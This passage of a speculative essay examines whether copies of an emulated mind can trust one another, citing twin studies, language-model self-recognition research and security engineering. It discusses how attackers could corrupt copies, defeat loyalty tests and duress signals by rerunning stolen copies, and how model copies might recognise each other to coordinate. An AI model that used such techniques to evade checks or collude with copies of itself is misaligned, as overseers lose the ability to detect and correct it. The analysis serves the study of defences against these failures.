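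This reasoning is weaker when Anna.2 is offered a private bribe. No other Anna faces the same choice, so if she accepts, it does not mean that 999 others are accepting too. She could think of herself as deciding for every Anna who ever receives such an offer, but if she expects offers to be rare, that gives her little reason to refuse the money.

### How twins cooperate

Nobody can test copies in a prisoner's dilemma, but psychologists have tested twins. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged about 11 to 83, play repeated rounds of the game. The identical pairs cooperated more often and sustained cooperation more steadily. This fits the idea that likeness helps, but it doesn't show that the twins reasoned as duplicates, because players in a repeated game can also cooperate to avoid retaliation or out of fondness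 for their twin.

The results of other studies are less consistent. In *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, Loh and Elliott (1998) had 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs of young children in Singapore pull for marbles. When the twins had to take turns being rewarded, the fraternal pairs competed more. But when every success rewarded both children, the identical pairs were markedly more competitive, because they fought over who would use which end of the apparatus. Loh and Elliott suggest that neither identical twin was securely dominant. Two new Annas could have the same trouble, since their shared past doesn't determine which of them should go first.

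*Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018) reports on 883 twins aged six and a half, who did a task for themselves and then for their twin. Identical and fraternal twins did not differ significantly in how much they did for each other. The results suggested that children help a twin who helps them.

For *Altruistic Behavior among Twins* (2017), Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues interviewed 1,443 middle-aged and older twins in Spain by telephone. On a scale from 0 to 10, identical twins rated their readiness to die for their twin at 7.91 on average, compared with 7.44 for fraternal twins of the same sex. The difference between women (8.21) and men (7.14) was more than twice as large. Identical and same-sex fraternal twins were about equally willing to fight for their twin. These ratings are only statements, which the twins could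 make by telephone without risking anything.

Some of the identical twins in this study grew up in families that believed they were fraternal. They scored 7.86, almost as high as the identical twins whose families knew the truth (8.03). Simply believing one is a duplicate may therefore do little to create loyalty, though the comparison included only 152 mislabelled people.

Together, the studies suggest that identical twins cooperate somewhat more than fraternal twins in some situations. This falls far short of the trust Hanson expects in clans. Twins share genes and usually a childhood home, but each has always had her own memories, whereas newly made copies share every memory. The twin studies can't show whether sharing memories would make copies cooperate far better than twins do or quarrel more over the life they both remember.

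### A template that has passed its tests

Only the last of the four arguments relies on testing Annas, with the psychological tests and staged situations that Shulman would use to check the loyalty of a saved state. A new employee normally takes years to earn trust, but a new Anna would arrive with the test record of every earlier copy.

If 3,000 copies faced a realistic temptation in slightly different circumstances and none gave in, the clan could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 would give in under those conditions (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05). However, at a rate of one in 1,000, there would still be about a thousand betrayals if a million copies each faced the temptation once. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. At a subjective hour each, that is about 340 years of experience, which a clan with plenty of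 hardware could run in parallel.

The argument depends on real temptations resembling the staged ones. Loyalty tests will have the same gaps as the clan's other experiments on its members, and a clean record may make those gaps more dangerous, because the clan will have relaxed its other precautions.

The record also describes the saved state, not the person a copy becomes after a year of work. Replacing copies early, as Shulman suggests, would limit this change, but a clan that relied on early replacement would have to fill its most trusted jobs with copies that had very little experience of them.

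In his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson observes that genetic and cultural evolution have long been adapting human minds to strongly loyal teams, and seem to have done it well. He therefore doubts that a clan could keep selecting for loyalty without making its minds worse at something else, such as mental agility.

### Shared values or contracts

Hanson mainly disagrees with Shulman about how much shared values achieve. He notes that successful organisms and organisations tend to enforce shared values on small scales and much less on large ones. For example, a single brain is more unified than a family, and a firm more than a nation. He also writes that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination".

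This could happen in a clan. Two Annas on guard duty hear a noise, and each wants someone to raise the alarm but assumes the other has done it. Being alike can make matters worse when the copies need to do different things. If each Anna would search the ground floor 80 per cent of the time and the upper floor otherwise, they will pick the same floor 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people who tossed coins would do so only half the time. The clan could solve the problem by agreeing beforehand that the lower-numbered copy takes the ground floor.

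Keeping values the same may also be difficult. Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that is easy to store and can be used everywhere. In a large mind, values may not be clearly separate from everything else, and copies that adapt to different work may change their values too.

To support his preference for property rights, contracts and trade, Hanson points to farmers, who have long worked hard because they would starve if their land produced too little. Nobody had to give them all the same values. Since clans need property rights against outsiders anyway, applying the same rules among copies should add little burden. In a note at the end of the post, he concedes that where one intensely trained emulation supplies all the workers for some range of tasks, those copies will find it easier to coordinate on values, and will coordinate a bit better as a result.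 But he sees no reason to expect this to extend to much larger groups.

The more secure method probably depends on how long a copy will live. A contract works through the threat of loss, and a copy who will end in an hour has little to lose. She has also had almost no time to diverge, so Shulman's methods suit her well. A copy with a twenty-year career has had time to change, but she also has savings and a reputation that a contract can put at risk. Hanson's objections are therefore strongest for long-lived copies. Short-lived copies do most of the work in his scenario, and with them a clan might have to rely largely on shared values or on penalties that affect someone they care about.

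### What a clan gains from trust

If trust is justified, a clan is harder to bribe. Suppose a betrayal would cost each of 1,000 members 100 units and bring the attacker all 100,000. A purely selfish member would do it for anything over 100. If she gave each other member's loss a tenth of the weight she gives her own, she would want over 10,090, which would still leave the attacker a large profit. If she cared about the others as much as herself, she would want over 100,000, and the attacker couldn't profit. So in a large clan, even mild concern for the others greatly raises the bribe needed, though it doesn't rule out betrayal.

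Trust also reduces the need for supervision. If 1,000 workers need one supervisor for every ten, the total staff is 1,100. If they needed only one for every fifty, it would be 1,020, or about 7 per cent fewer. In the fierce competition that Shulman expects, even that saving could matter, so clans might be under strong pressure to supervise as little as they dared.

Members who trust each other should also spend less time quarrelling and guarding against each other. But Hanson expects harmony to take effort. He predicts that clans will keep their members from arguing or competing, and that avoiding direct meetings will help members bond. These precautions make sense if copies are likely to clash when they want the same thing.

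The largest benefit may be fewer betrayals by insiders. A disloyal member already has access and knows the routines, so defences against outsiders do little to stop her. Tests could remove an unreliable template before anyone copies it, and concern for the clan could restrain copies who later face temptations that the tests didn't cover.

The loyalty that makes copies less likely to betray their clan could also make them more likely to betray outsiders, including their employers. If one Anna handles a company's money and another checks the accounts, the auditor may protect the cashier. Hanson expects nepotism within clans to be a bigger problem than family nepotism is for us, and thinks emulations will need strong policies to suppress it.

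### When sameness stops being evidence

All four arguments start from the belief that the other copy is still the same in the ways that matter. A captor who corrupts Anna.2 can leave her memories, voice and sense of humour alone, so she can still recall what happened when Anna was six. If a corrupted Anna and a loyal one would show these signs equally often, the signs can't help anyone tell them apart.

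Corrupted copies can make a large share of the dangerous requests even if they are rare, because they choose when to approach the others and what to ask for. Suppose one copy in 10,000 is corrupted. Loyal copies ask a colleague for a vault code once in 1,000 days on average, and corrupted ones ask every day. About one request in eleven then comes from a corrupted copy. An Anna who considers only how rare corruption is will badly underestimate the danger of such a request.

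Once Anna.2 has been corrupted, Anna.1 can no longer predict her by introspection, which shows only what an uncorrupted Anna would do. The captor can also exploit Anna.1's concern for Anna.2. In the prisoner's dilemma, Anna.1 cooperates because she expects Anna.2 to reason as she does, so Anna.2 can defect, take $1,001,000 and leave Anna.1 with nothing. The template's record accurately describes Anna.2 only as she was before anyone changed her.

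Identity checks may not help either, if they establish only that this is Anna.2 and not whether she is still loyal. Hanson's property rights can limit the damage a disloyal copy does, though he doesn't mention this advantage in his reply to Shulman. If the bank lets each copy spend no more than $1,000 without a second approval, a corrupted Anna can take only $1,000 on her own, even if the whole clan still trusts her.

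## Telling a true copy from an impostor or a corrupted copy

A spending limit restricts the damage a disloyal Anna can do, but the clan would still like to know which Anna is disloyal. Hanson expects emulations can usually verify who they are dealing with, but even the real Anna.2 may be disloyal because someone is threatening her, has won her over or has altered her mind.

### Four kinds of impostor

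An impostor is anyone who passes for a clan member in good standing without being one. The simplest kind is an outsider who imitates a member without having a copy of Anna's mind to consult. The outsider may be a human, an emulation of somebody else, or a program.

A thief, by contrast, may hold a stolen copy of Anna that he has not altered. She is as loyal as ever, but she acts against the clan because he has threatened her or because she believes she is at her desk on an ordinary afternoon.

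Someone may also persuade a genuine member to change sides. She knows whom she now serves, and nobody has stolen her or tampered with her saved state.

Finally, an attacker may have edited a copy's mind. She may have no memory of the change and sincerely believe that she is loyal.

An attacker can combine these methods, for instance by persuading a stolen duplicate and substituting her for the original. The table covers each case separately, on the assumption that the attacker knows which test the clan uses.

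| Test | Outsider imitating a member | Stolen copy, deceived or coerced | Member persuaded to change sides | Copy with an edited mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about shared memories | Stops him unless he has studied her life or can consult a copy | Fails, except on memories newer than the theft | Fails | Fails unless the edit damaged her memories |
| Prearranged duress signal | Stops him if members must also give an all-clear sign he doesn't know | Works only if she knows she is a captive and he doesn't know the signal | Fails | Fails |
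| Familiarity with manner and reasoning | Stops careless imitators | May reveal fear, but misses a copy who thinks nothing is wrong | Gives a weak hint at best | Reveals clumsy edits |
| Cryptographic credentials | Stop him unless he has stolen a signing device | Stop a duplicate who lacks the device | Fail | Fail |
| Records of copy history | Expose a member whom nobody registered | May expose a duplicate | Fail, though recordings may show who persuaded her | May expose an unexplained gap |
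| Comparison with a saved state | Stops him | Fails, because she matches | Shows a change, but not whether it is corrupt | Has the best chance of success |
| Mind-reading | Stops anyone whose brain doesn't correspond | May reveal fear, but not a deception she believes | Works if she thinks about it at the time | Fails if she believes she is loyal |

### Questions about the past

Suppose a caller claims to be Anna.2, and Anna.1 asks her five questions about their childhood. An outsider has a 10 per cent chance of guessing each answer, while a true copy has a 90 per cent chance of remembering it. If Anna.1 requires five correct answers, she will turn away 41 per cent of true copies. If she accepts four out of five, true copies pass 92 per cent of the time and a guesser passes about once in 2,200 attempts.

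Serious impostors, however, prepare for questions about the past. In 1556 Arnaud du Tilh arrived in a French village and claimed to be Martin Guerre, a peasant who had disappeared eight years earlier. He lived with Guerre's wife for about three years. When the real Guerre came back in 1560, during du Tilh's appeal, the judges questioned both men. Du Tilh, who had studied Guerre's life, answered at least as well as Guerre, who had forgotten some of it.

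An outsider can sometimes pass an identity check without knowing any of the answers. He calls Anna.3 while talking to Anna.1, asks Anna.3 each of Anna.1's questions and relays her answers. Anna.1 thinks she is checking a caller, and Anna.3 thinks she is chatting with a relative.

Someone who holds a copy doesn't need such tricks, because he can ask her. If she lies, he can restart her from a saved state in a setting where she sees no reason to lie.

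Recent memories are more useful. If the thief copied Anna.2 in June, and Anna.1 had lunch with the real Anna.2 in July, the duplicate can't say what they talked about. But only those two can use that lunch as a test, and a worker who has existed for an hour may have no recent memories in common with anyone. Hanson also expects emulations to save audio-visual recordings of their lives. A thief who steals the July recordings can show them to the duplicate before she calls Anna.1.

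A duress signal is a prearranged sign that lets a captive warn her friends without alerting her captor. In 1942, German counter-intelligence captured Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator working for Britain's Special Operations Executive, and made him keep transmitting to London. Lauwers was supposed to make deliberate mistakes at agreed places in his messages to show that he was free. He lied to his captors about this check and left the mistakes out, but London apparently attributed the omission to carelessness and went on to send dozens of agents, whom the Germans captured.

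Lauwers could mislead his captors because they had only one of him. A captor with Anna's saved state could have her write the same letter a hundred times under threat and a hundred times while believing she was free. If she mentions the weather only in the letters written under threat, the weather is probably the signal. The captor may not even need to find the signal, since he can send one of the other letters. Anna thought she was free when she wrote those, so she had no reason to include a warning.

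### Manner and habits of thought

Anna.1 might instead listen for the caller's rhythm, jokes and way of working through a problem. Copies share mistakes as well as skills, so she could also give the caller a problem that Annas usually get wrong in a particular way. A correct answer would suggest that the caller was an outsider.

Some recent experiments suggest that writing style identifies a family of minds better than an individual member. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name the author of a single text. For texts by models from the three largest laboratories, the best model named the right laboratory 99.8 per cent of the time. But it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, partly, it seems, because those models were too new for it to know well. Knowing a writer's style also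 made imitation possible. One model wrote two comments in the style of each of 166 Reddit users whose real comments it could recognise. It then attributed at least one of the two to the right user in 45 per cent of cases. The study did not test whether the imitations would fool human readers.

A clan can recognise a copy of its own mind more easily than it can tell whether that copy has been compromised. A copy of Anna that has been stolen, or persuaded to help an attacker, still has Anna's manner because it is still Anna. A frightened captive may sound tense, but so may a loyal copy facing a deadline. If Shulman is right that most alterations to a mind would leave it impaired, clumsy edits would show in ordinary conversation, but an attacker with many copies could discard the ones that sounded wrong.

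### Self-recognition in language models

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can recognise their own answers to questions modelled on a bank's security questions. One concern was that two copies of a model might act as lawyers on opposite sides of a case. A copy that recognised the other could use itself to predict the other side's moves. Ten models wrote questions meant to reveal who had answered them, all ten answered, and each then tried to pick out its own answers. The study found no consistent self-recognition. The models tended to choose the best answer, so weaker models often preferred a stronger model's. Some questions let a particular model identify its own answer more than 90 per cent of the time, often because of distinctive formatting or a stock opening. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported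 a similar result with ten newer models. When asked whether they had written a given text, the models were right 82 per cent of the time on short texts and 72 per cent on long ones, compared with 90 per cent for always answering "no".

Later work did find self-recognition in at least one model. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave a probability of 85 to 88 per cent that it had written its own one-sentence summaries, and close to zero for summaries by humans. But it was similarly confident that it had written summaries by the base model it was trained from. Anna.1 would be in roughly the same position, able to tell itself from a stranger but having trouble telling itself from a closely related mind. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) adds that trained models can sometimes report that somebody else wrote the start of their answer. This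 is some reason to hope that a mind might notice interference with what it has just said, but very little reason to expect that an edited mind would notice the edit.

### Secret handshakes

Biologists and economists have long studied how cooperators can recognise one another, and what happens when cheats copy the signal they use. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) imagined mutants with a signal that does not lower their fitness, who cooperate with anyone who gives the same signal and protect themselves against everyone else.

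In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, everybody gets 1 if everybody defects. If 10 per cent of the population uses the secret handshake, those players get 2 from each other and 1 from the rest, an average of 1.1, so they do better than ordinary defectors and spread. But a cheat who gives the handshake and then defects gets 3 from them and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1.2, so cheats spread even faster. Robson concluded that in a game played only once, the better outcome can be reached temporarily but not permanently. He was much more hopeful about the repeated game, where his argument seems to make cooperation inevitable in the end.

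*Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) examines what happens after cheats appear. Once cheats have ruined one handshake, a new group can start with another, so the population cycles between cooperation and defection. As mutations become extremely rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average. With more frequent mutations, the simulations sometimes sustained cooperation for long periods. Cooperation was generally more common when the reward for mutual cooperation was much larger than for mutual defection and cheating added little to it, although in some cases raising the reward for cheating increased cooperation.

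A clan can agree on a new handshake within hours, while an evolving population has to wait for a mutation. But the clan has to tell the loyal members and nobody else, so it must already know who they are. It can also ask each member to sign a fresh random number digitally. An eavesdropper can't reuse that signature, but anyone who has the signing device can still pass the test.

A University of Southampton team used a secret handshake in a 2004 computer tournament held for the twentieth anniversary of Robert Axelrod's contests in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The team entered 60 of the 223 programs, and each opened with a known sequence of five to ten moves. When two programs recognised each other by this sequence, one gave up its own score by cooperating every time while the other defected. Against any other opponent, they defected to keep its score down. Southampton took the top three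 places, while many of its other programs finished near the bottom.

These programs were something like one of Shulman's superorganisms, with most members giving up their own score for the team. But they recognised each other only by a sequence of moves, so a rival who had learned the sequence could have benefited from the same sacrifices. The team later showed how to use error-correcting codes so that its programs could still recognise each other when the tournament changed some moves at random. This helps a genuine member whose sequence is garbled, much as accepting four correct answers out of five helps a copy who has forgotten her teacher's name, but it doesn't stop a cheat who performs the sequence perfectly.

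### Tags and borrowed scents

Cooperators might not need a special signal if they helped whoever resembled them. In the model from *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001), every agent has a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. It helps, at some loss to itself, any agent whose tag differs from its own by no more than its tolerance. An agent with a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.02 would help one at 0.51 but not one at 0.60. An Anna who trusted only copies that had diverged little from her would be following a similar rule.

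Roberts and Sherratt (2002) objected in *Does similarity breed cooperation?* that the model requires agents with identical tags to cooperate. The distance between two identical tags is zero, so even the least tolerant agent must help. If agents could have the tag and still refuse, similarity would no longer reliably predict their behaviour. In a reply under the same title, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2002) accepted that their agents always donate when their tags are identical.

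The objection matters a great deal for clans because the original model leaves out agents like a corrupted Anna, who is as similar to Anna.1 as any loyal copy but doesn't cooperate. In later models that include such cheats, cooperation can sometimes survive, for instance where agents deal mostly with their neighbours, or where cooperators keep switching to tags that cheats have not yet copied. Copies of one person have less room to switch tags, because they can't change the childhood they share.

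Ants recognise nestmates largely by the mixture of waxy hydrocarbons on their bodies, and some other insects exploit this. The caterpillars of some large blue butterflies produce a mixture so similar to that of certain *Myrmica* ants that workers carry them into the nest and feed them alongside the brood. The beetle *Myrmecaphodius excavaticollis* picks up its scent from the fire ants it lives among. Robert Vander Meer and Daniel Wojcik reported in 1982 that when beetles were moved to a colony of another fire-ant species, they lost the old hosts' hydrocarbons and acquired those of the new hosts.

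The caterpillar is like an outsider who has learned to imitate Anna, and a colony with a sharper sense of smell might detect it. That would help less against the beetle, because its scent really does come from the colony. The scent shows where an insect has been living. Similarly, Anna's memories show what a mind has lived through but not what it intends to do next.

### Credentials and copy histories

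Giving each copy a separate signing key stops outsiders from impersonating a copy. It also stops a stolen duplicate, unless the thief took the device that holds the key. But a valid signature shows only that somebody with access to Anna.2's device approved the message. The signature would still be valid if somebody had persuaded Anna.2 to sign or had edited her mind overnight.

Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of copy history, which keys can't provide. The clan might log every copying, archiving, restoring and deletion, and include in each entry a short mathematical fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who altered an old entry would have to change every later fingerprint too, and other members would notice if they had kept copies of the original fingerprints.

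Suppose the log shows one running Anna.2, on a machine in the north of the city, and a second Anna.2 calls from the south. At least one of them is a duplicate, but the log doesn't show which is the original, and both may believe that they are. Location can't settle the question, because copies also move legitimately. Hanson thinks emulations will travel partly by swapping places with other copies of themselves. The log therefore has to track each copy as it moves rather than identify it by its location.

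Logs can also reveal missing time. If the emulation program counts how long each mind has run, and Anna.2's count is three subjective hours above the figure in the log, somebody ran her without logging it. But a careful thief would reset the count, and a thief who copied her, questioned the duplicate and deleted it would leave the original's count unchanged.

The clan can't learn from any of these records that Anna.2 has changed her mind after a conversation. It might learn this from the recordings of her life, if she had kept recording, since they would show whom she met and what he told her. But a recording of an entire life takes a very long time to watch, and somebody would have to know what to look for.

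### Comparing a copy with her earlier self

If the clan suspects that someone has edited Anna.2, it can compare her present state with last year's archive, but the comparison will also show the changes caused by ordinary experience. Suppose the archive records the strengths of 100 trillion connections and ordinary experience alters 1 per cent of them in a year. The clan would then have no obvious way to pick out an edit to a million connections from a trillion ordinary changes.

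Comparing a copy with other copies can show how much change is normal. If most Annas who have spent a year in the same job differ from the archive by similar amounts, one who differs three times as much deserves attention. This catches large alterations, but an attacker who wants Anna.2 to trust one particular courier needs only a small one. A loyal Anna who had moved to a new city or lost a friend might differ from the archive far more than the altered copy.

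Replay would be a better test for edits, since identical copies given identical inputs stay identical. The clan could run Anna.2's archive from Monday morning, feed it everything she saw and heard that day, along with the same random numbers, and check whether the result matches her archive from Monday evening. If it doesn't, something other than her experience changed her.

Replaying a day takes as much computing as living it. A clan could reduce this by replaying only seven of the day's 144 five-minute segments, chosen at random, but it would then have about a one in twenty chance of catching a single edit. The clan would also have to protect the archives and the recorded inputs from the attacker. The Anna in the replay would live through that day again, including anything unpleasant in it.

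Replay doesn't help against persuasion. The arguments that persuaded Anna.2 were among her inputs, so the replayed Anna hears them too and changes sides at the same point.

To find a persuaded copy, the clan might have an earlier Anna question the copy about her loyalties, which is close to the veto that Bostrom and Shulman propose. But the earlier Anna would also find much to object to in sound copies. Anna before her divorce might be appalled by what Anna after it thinks of marriage. A clan that treated every such reaction as evidence of corruption would keep its members from learning anything important.

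Even with better instruments, a clan could not always tell whether a copy has been corrupted. Suppose Anna.2 discovers that the clan's treasurer is stealing from customers, and she goes to the police. To the treasurer, she looks like a member who has changed sides, and comparing her with her archive would reveal the same changes as if a criminal had turned her. Whether she is corrupt depends on whether what she heard was true and whether the clan deserves her loyalty, neither of which a brain scan can determine.

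### Reading another copy's mind

Hanson thinks surface mind-reading is possible. Anna.1's machine would copy the pattern of activity in some part of Anna.2's brain to the same part of Anna.1's, giving Anna.1 something like Anna.2's current thoughts. He expects teams to use mind-reading among themselves while hiding their expressions from outsiders.

An emulation of somebody else would have different wiring, so reading it would probably produce confusion, which would expose the impostor. As the copies diverge, the same pattern may come to mean slightly different things in Anna.1 and Anna.2, and the reading would become less accurate.

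An attacker who controls Anna.2's machine could send activity he had recorded earlier from a loyal Anna. To detect this, Anna.1 could name a random object and ask Anna.2 to picture it. A recording of Anna thinking about something else would fail this test. The attacker's best option would then be to secretly run a loyal duplicate and relay her thoughts, just as an outsider can relay Anna.3's answers to questions about childhood.

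If a persuaded Anna.2 thinks about her new loyalties for one minute in a hundred, ten genuine one-minute readings at random moments have only about a 10 per cent chance of catching her. Asking her directly whether she has betrayed the clan would probably make her think about betrayal, but it would do the same to a loyal Anna. An edited copy who believes that she is loyal would have no incriminating thoughts to find.

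Mind-reading could also endanger the reader. If an argument had converted Anna.2, Anna.1 would take it in on Anna.2's own terms when she read her mind, and it might convert her too. A temporary copy who ended after the reading would be a safer reader. Hanson expects police to use spurs who study private information and report only the violations they find, and a clan could limit its readers in the same way. Someone would still have to decide whether to believe the temporary copy's report, since the reading may have converted that copy.

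### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a clan of a million copies has 100 corrupted members, and it develops a test that catches 99 per cent of corrupted copies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound ones. The test would flag 99 of the corrupted copies and 9,999 of the 999,900 sound ones, so only about 1 per cent of the flagged copies would be corrupted.

In 2003 a panel of the US National Research Council made a similar calculation for the polygraph tests that government laboratories gave their staff. If ten of 10,000 employees were spies, a test with the accuracy the panel assumed would flag 1,598 innocent people when set to catch eight of the spies. The panel judged polygraphs too inaccurate for screening.

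Retesting the flagged copies would help if errors were independent. About half the copies flagged twice would be corrupted, and about 99 per cent of those flagged three times. But some sound copies will fail every time for a lasting reason, such as an unusual job or a bad year. If these account for only a tenth of the false alarms, about 1,000 sound copies will keep failing however often the clan repeats the test, and the share of flagged copies that are corrupted will never exceed about 9 per cent. A different test would help more than a third round of the same one.

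Choosing whom to test helps even more. In the earlier vault code example, about one request in eleven comes from a corrupted copy. If the clan gives the same test only to copies who ask for the code, about 91 per cent of its alarms will be correct, and about one in 1,000 of the copies who pass will be corrupted.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the copy. If a clan ends a flagged worker ten minutes into an hour-long task, it loses ten minutes of work, though the worker may object to being ended. Suspending an Anna with twenty years of experience does far more harm, and she may resent it for decades. An attacker could exploit this by making loyal copies look corrupted, so that the clan locks out its best people.

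The 99 per cent figure is doubtful if the attacker can practise. If he has a stolen copy and can run the test himself, he can corrupt her in many slightly different ways and send the clan only a version that passes. If each version has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing, 300 attempts give him a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does.

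## Reducing the danger without losing the trust

The case against clans also depends on the premise that a clan cannot change what its members share fast enough to prevent the damage. A clan can usually change passphrases in time, but usually not temperament. It can still decide how long each copy of Anna runs, what she knows, how closely she resembles the others and whom she works with.

### Short lives and fresh starts

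Shulman proposes replacing copies early to stop their values from drifting, and this would also remove any corruption an attacker had introduced. Suppose a clan has 1,000 Annas at work, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per hour of becoming corrupted, and nobody ever notices. If the clan replaces each Anna after 2,000 hours of work, about 570 of them are corrupted at any given time, on average. If it replaces each one after ten hours, the average falls to about five.

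Computer engineers do something similar with groups of servers that must agree on a result. *Proactive Service Migration for Long-Running Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (2008) describes a scheme by Castro and Liskov that periodically reboots every server and refreshes its data, even when nobody has detected a fault. The group stays reliable as long as an attacker can't compromise more than a set number of servers in the time it takes to refresh them all.

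Regularly restoring copies helps a clan most when an attacker needs several corrupted copies at once. Suppose any three of five treasurers can approve a payment, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance per day of becoming corrupted. If the clan restores all five every night, the chance that an attacker controls three at once at some point in a year is about 0.36 per cent. If it restores them once a month, the chance is about 77 per cent. But restoring a treasurer doesn't retrieve any secrets she has already given away.

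A restored Anna is also as easy to corrupt as she was the first time. *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (2012) makes the same point about servers. Restoring a server removes the intrusion, but the attacker may get in again through the same vulnerability, so restorations have to happen more often than intrusions. If an attacker can reach every Anna as soon as she starts and needs ten minutes to corrupt her, an Anna who lives for an hour is corrupted for fifty minutes of it. To prevent this, each Anna would have to live for less than ten minutes, which is too short for most jobs.

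Rollback also destroys useful changes. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) mentions a malware-removal tool that can't separate malicious changes to a computer's storage from harmless ones, so it reverses both. A copy of Anna restored to last week's state loses a week of skill along with the corruption. She also forgets the attack, so somebody else has to keep a record of it and warn her. Hanson thinks that even without an attack, using spurs, which last a working day at most, would cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from their tasks.

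A clan could lose less by restoring copies only when it has some reason to suspect corruption. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) presents a system called TOLERANCE, which uses feedback control to decide when to recover a server. Suppose Anna has learned things worth 200 units since her last save, and leaving a corrupted Anna at her desk would do 10,000 units of harm. The clan should restore her once it thinks the chance of corruption is above 2 per cent. If it saved her five minutes ago, she would lose almost nothing, so a slight suspicion is enough. The difficulty is knowing how far back to go, because last night's save is no use if somebody won her over last week.

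The drawback people would probably find hardest to accept is the number of copies who end. Hanson expects emulations to see this as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. Shulman notes that, on some views of survival, replacing an emulation with a copy made the night before is no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. If an Anna doesn't share these views, the clan's own defence has made her vulnerable, because an attacker can offer to keep her running after her hour is up. He could make the same offer to every hourly worker. Short lives are therefore safest when the template has continued to accept them in realistic tests.

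### Keeping copies ignorant

The clan can also arrange for a captured copy to know very little. Giving each copy its own keys helps, and Hanson's safe helps more, because two spurs can discuss a secret inside it and only a single yes or no comes out.

Each answer reveals only one bit, but an attacker who has corrupted the spurs that Anna puts into the safe can combine the answers into a coded message. Forty answers could identify one passphrase out of about a trillion (2⁴⁰). The clan would have to ration use of the safe and watch for anyone who uses it unusually often.

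The safe is better at protecting the secret than at ensuring a sound judgement. Anna's spur might convince the partner's spur with a dishonest argument, and because both end afterwards, nobody outside can examine what she said. That risk seems acceptable for a small business deal, but it is more worrying when rulers use safes to reassure wary citizens, as Hanson also suggests.

Ordinary restrictions on access would probably protect a clan better than safes. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) simulated attacks on computer networks in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*. The two most effective defences were reducing the number of vulnerabilities (or keeping attackers from obtaining the means to exploit them) and blocking every communication that nobody had explicitly authorised. A courier who can contact only her dispatcher and the customer can't reveal much,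 and if somebody corrupts her, she has hardly anyone to recruit.

But even a courier who knows no secrets has Anna's whole temperament, so a thief can look for psychological weaknesses in her just as well as in the treasurer.

Ignorance can also make copies easier to deceive. If the courier doesn't know which offices the clan has, she won't notice that the address on her new instructions isn't one of them. A copy who knows why a rule exists can more easily spot a request that defeats its purpose.

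### Separately trained lines

If the main danger is that a way of manipulating one copy works on nearly all of them, the clan can try to make its members less alike. One way is to branch the template early and give each branch its own teachers, work and friends for some years before copying it for employment. The copies from each branch form a line.

Some invented percentages illustrate the possible gain. Suppose a clan has 1,000 members, and a lever that an attacker finds in one copy works on 80 per cent of them, or about 800 copies. If the clan were instead divided into ten separately trained lines of 100, the lever might work on 80 per cent of its own line and 20 per cent of the others. It would then reach 80 copies in the first line and 180 elsewhere, about 260 in all. If it takes 501 members to control the clan's money, the attacker would have enough copies in the undivided clan but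 far too few in the divided one.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few lines. On the same assumptions, two lines would cut the total from 800 to 500 and five would cut it to 320, but going from ten lines to twenty would save only another 30 copies. The total stays above 200 with any number of lines, because the lever still works on a fifth of the copies.

That 20 per cent is the least certain number in the example, and it may hide a worse problem. Perhaps three levers in four depend on recent experience and work only within one line, while the fourth depends on something from Anna's childhood and works on 80 per cent of all copies. The average rate in the other lines is still 20 per cent, and the average loss is still 260. But one time in four the attacker gets 800 copies, as if the clan had no lines. An attacker who knew about the lines would look for levers of this kind. Chen and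 colleagues likewise found that people who assume vulnerabilities are independent overestimate how much effort diversity adds for an attacker.

They also found that diversity doesn't always make a whole network more secure, because much depends on how good each version is. A clan that split one training budget ten ways might end up with ten badly prepared lines. If the lever then worked on 90 per cent of its own line and 70 per cent of the others, it would reach 720 copies, and the clan would have gained very little.

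Schneier was one of the security specialists who warned about Microsoft's dominance in 2003, but in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) he gives several reasons for caution about diversifying. He argues that one operating system configured by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff. A clan faces a similar choice. If it spent the cost of ten trainings on hardening a single template, and this cut the lever's success rate from 80 per cent to below 26 per cent, it would lose fewer copies than the divided clan. Nobody knows whether training can protect a mind that well.

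Schneier also thinks that two varieties are little better than one, but in the example the second line brings the largest single improvement. He adds that a diverse network is less secure because an attacker can come in through any part of it, which is right whenever one corrupted copy is enough. If every Anna can open the vault, it hardly matters whether the attacker can turn 800 of them or 260, and ten lines give him ten chances to find one that he can turn easily. The clan would therefore also have to change the rules for the vault, for instance by requiring three Annas from different lines. A lever from one line would then work on all three with a probability of at most 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for three Annas from an undivided clan. This again assumes that their reactions are independent.

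Schneier also observes that the Storm worm infected only one to ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Even computers with the same software had different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. Annas in an undivided clan would get some of the same protection, despite having identical minds, if they worked for different employers, behind different filters and with different colleagues. The figure of 800 assumes that the attacker's message reaches all of them.

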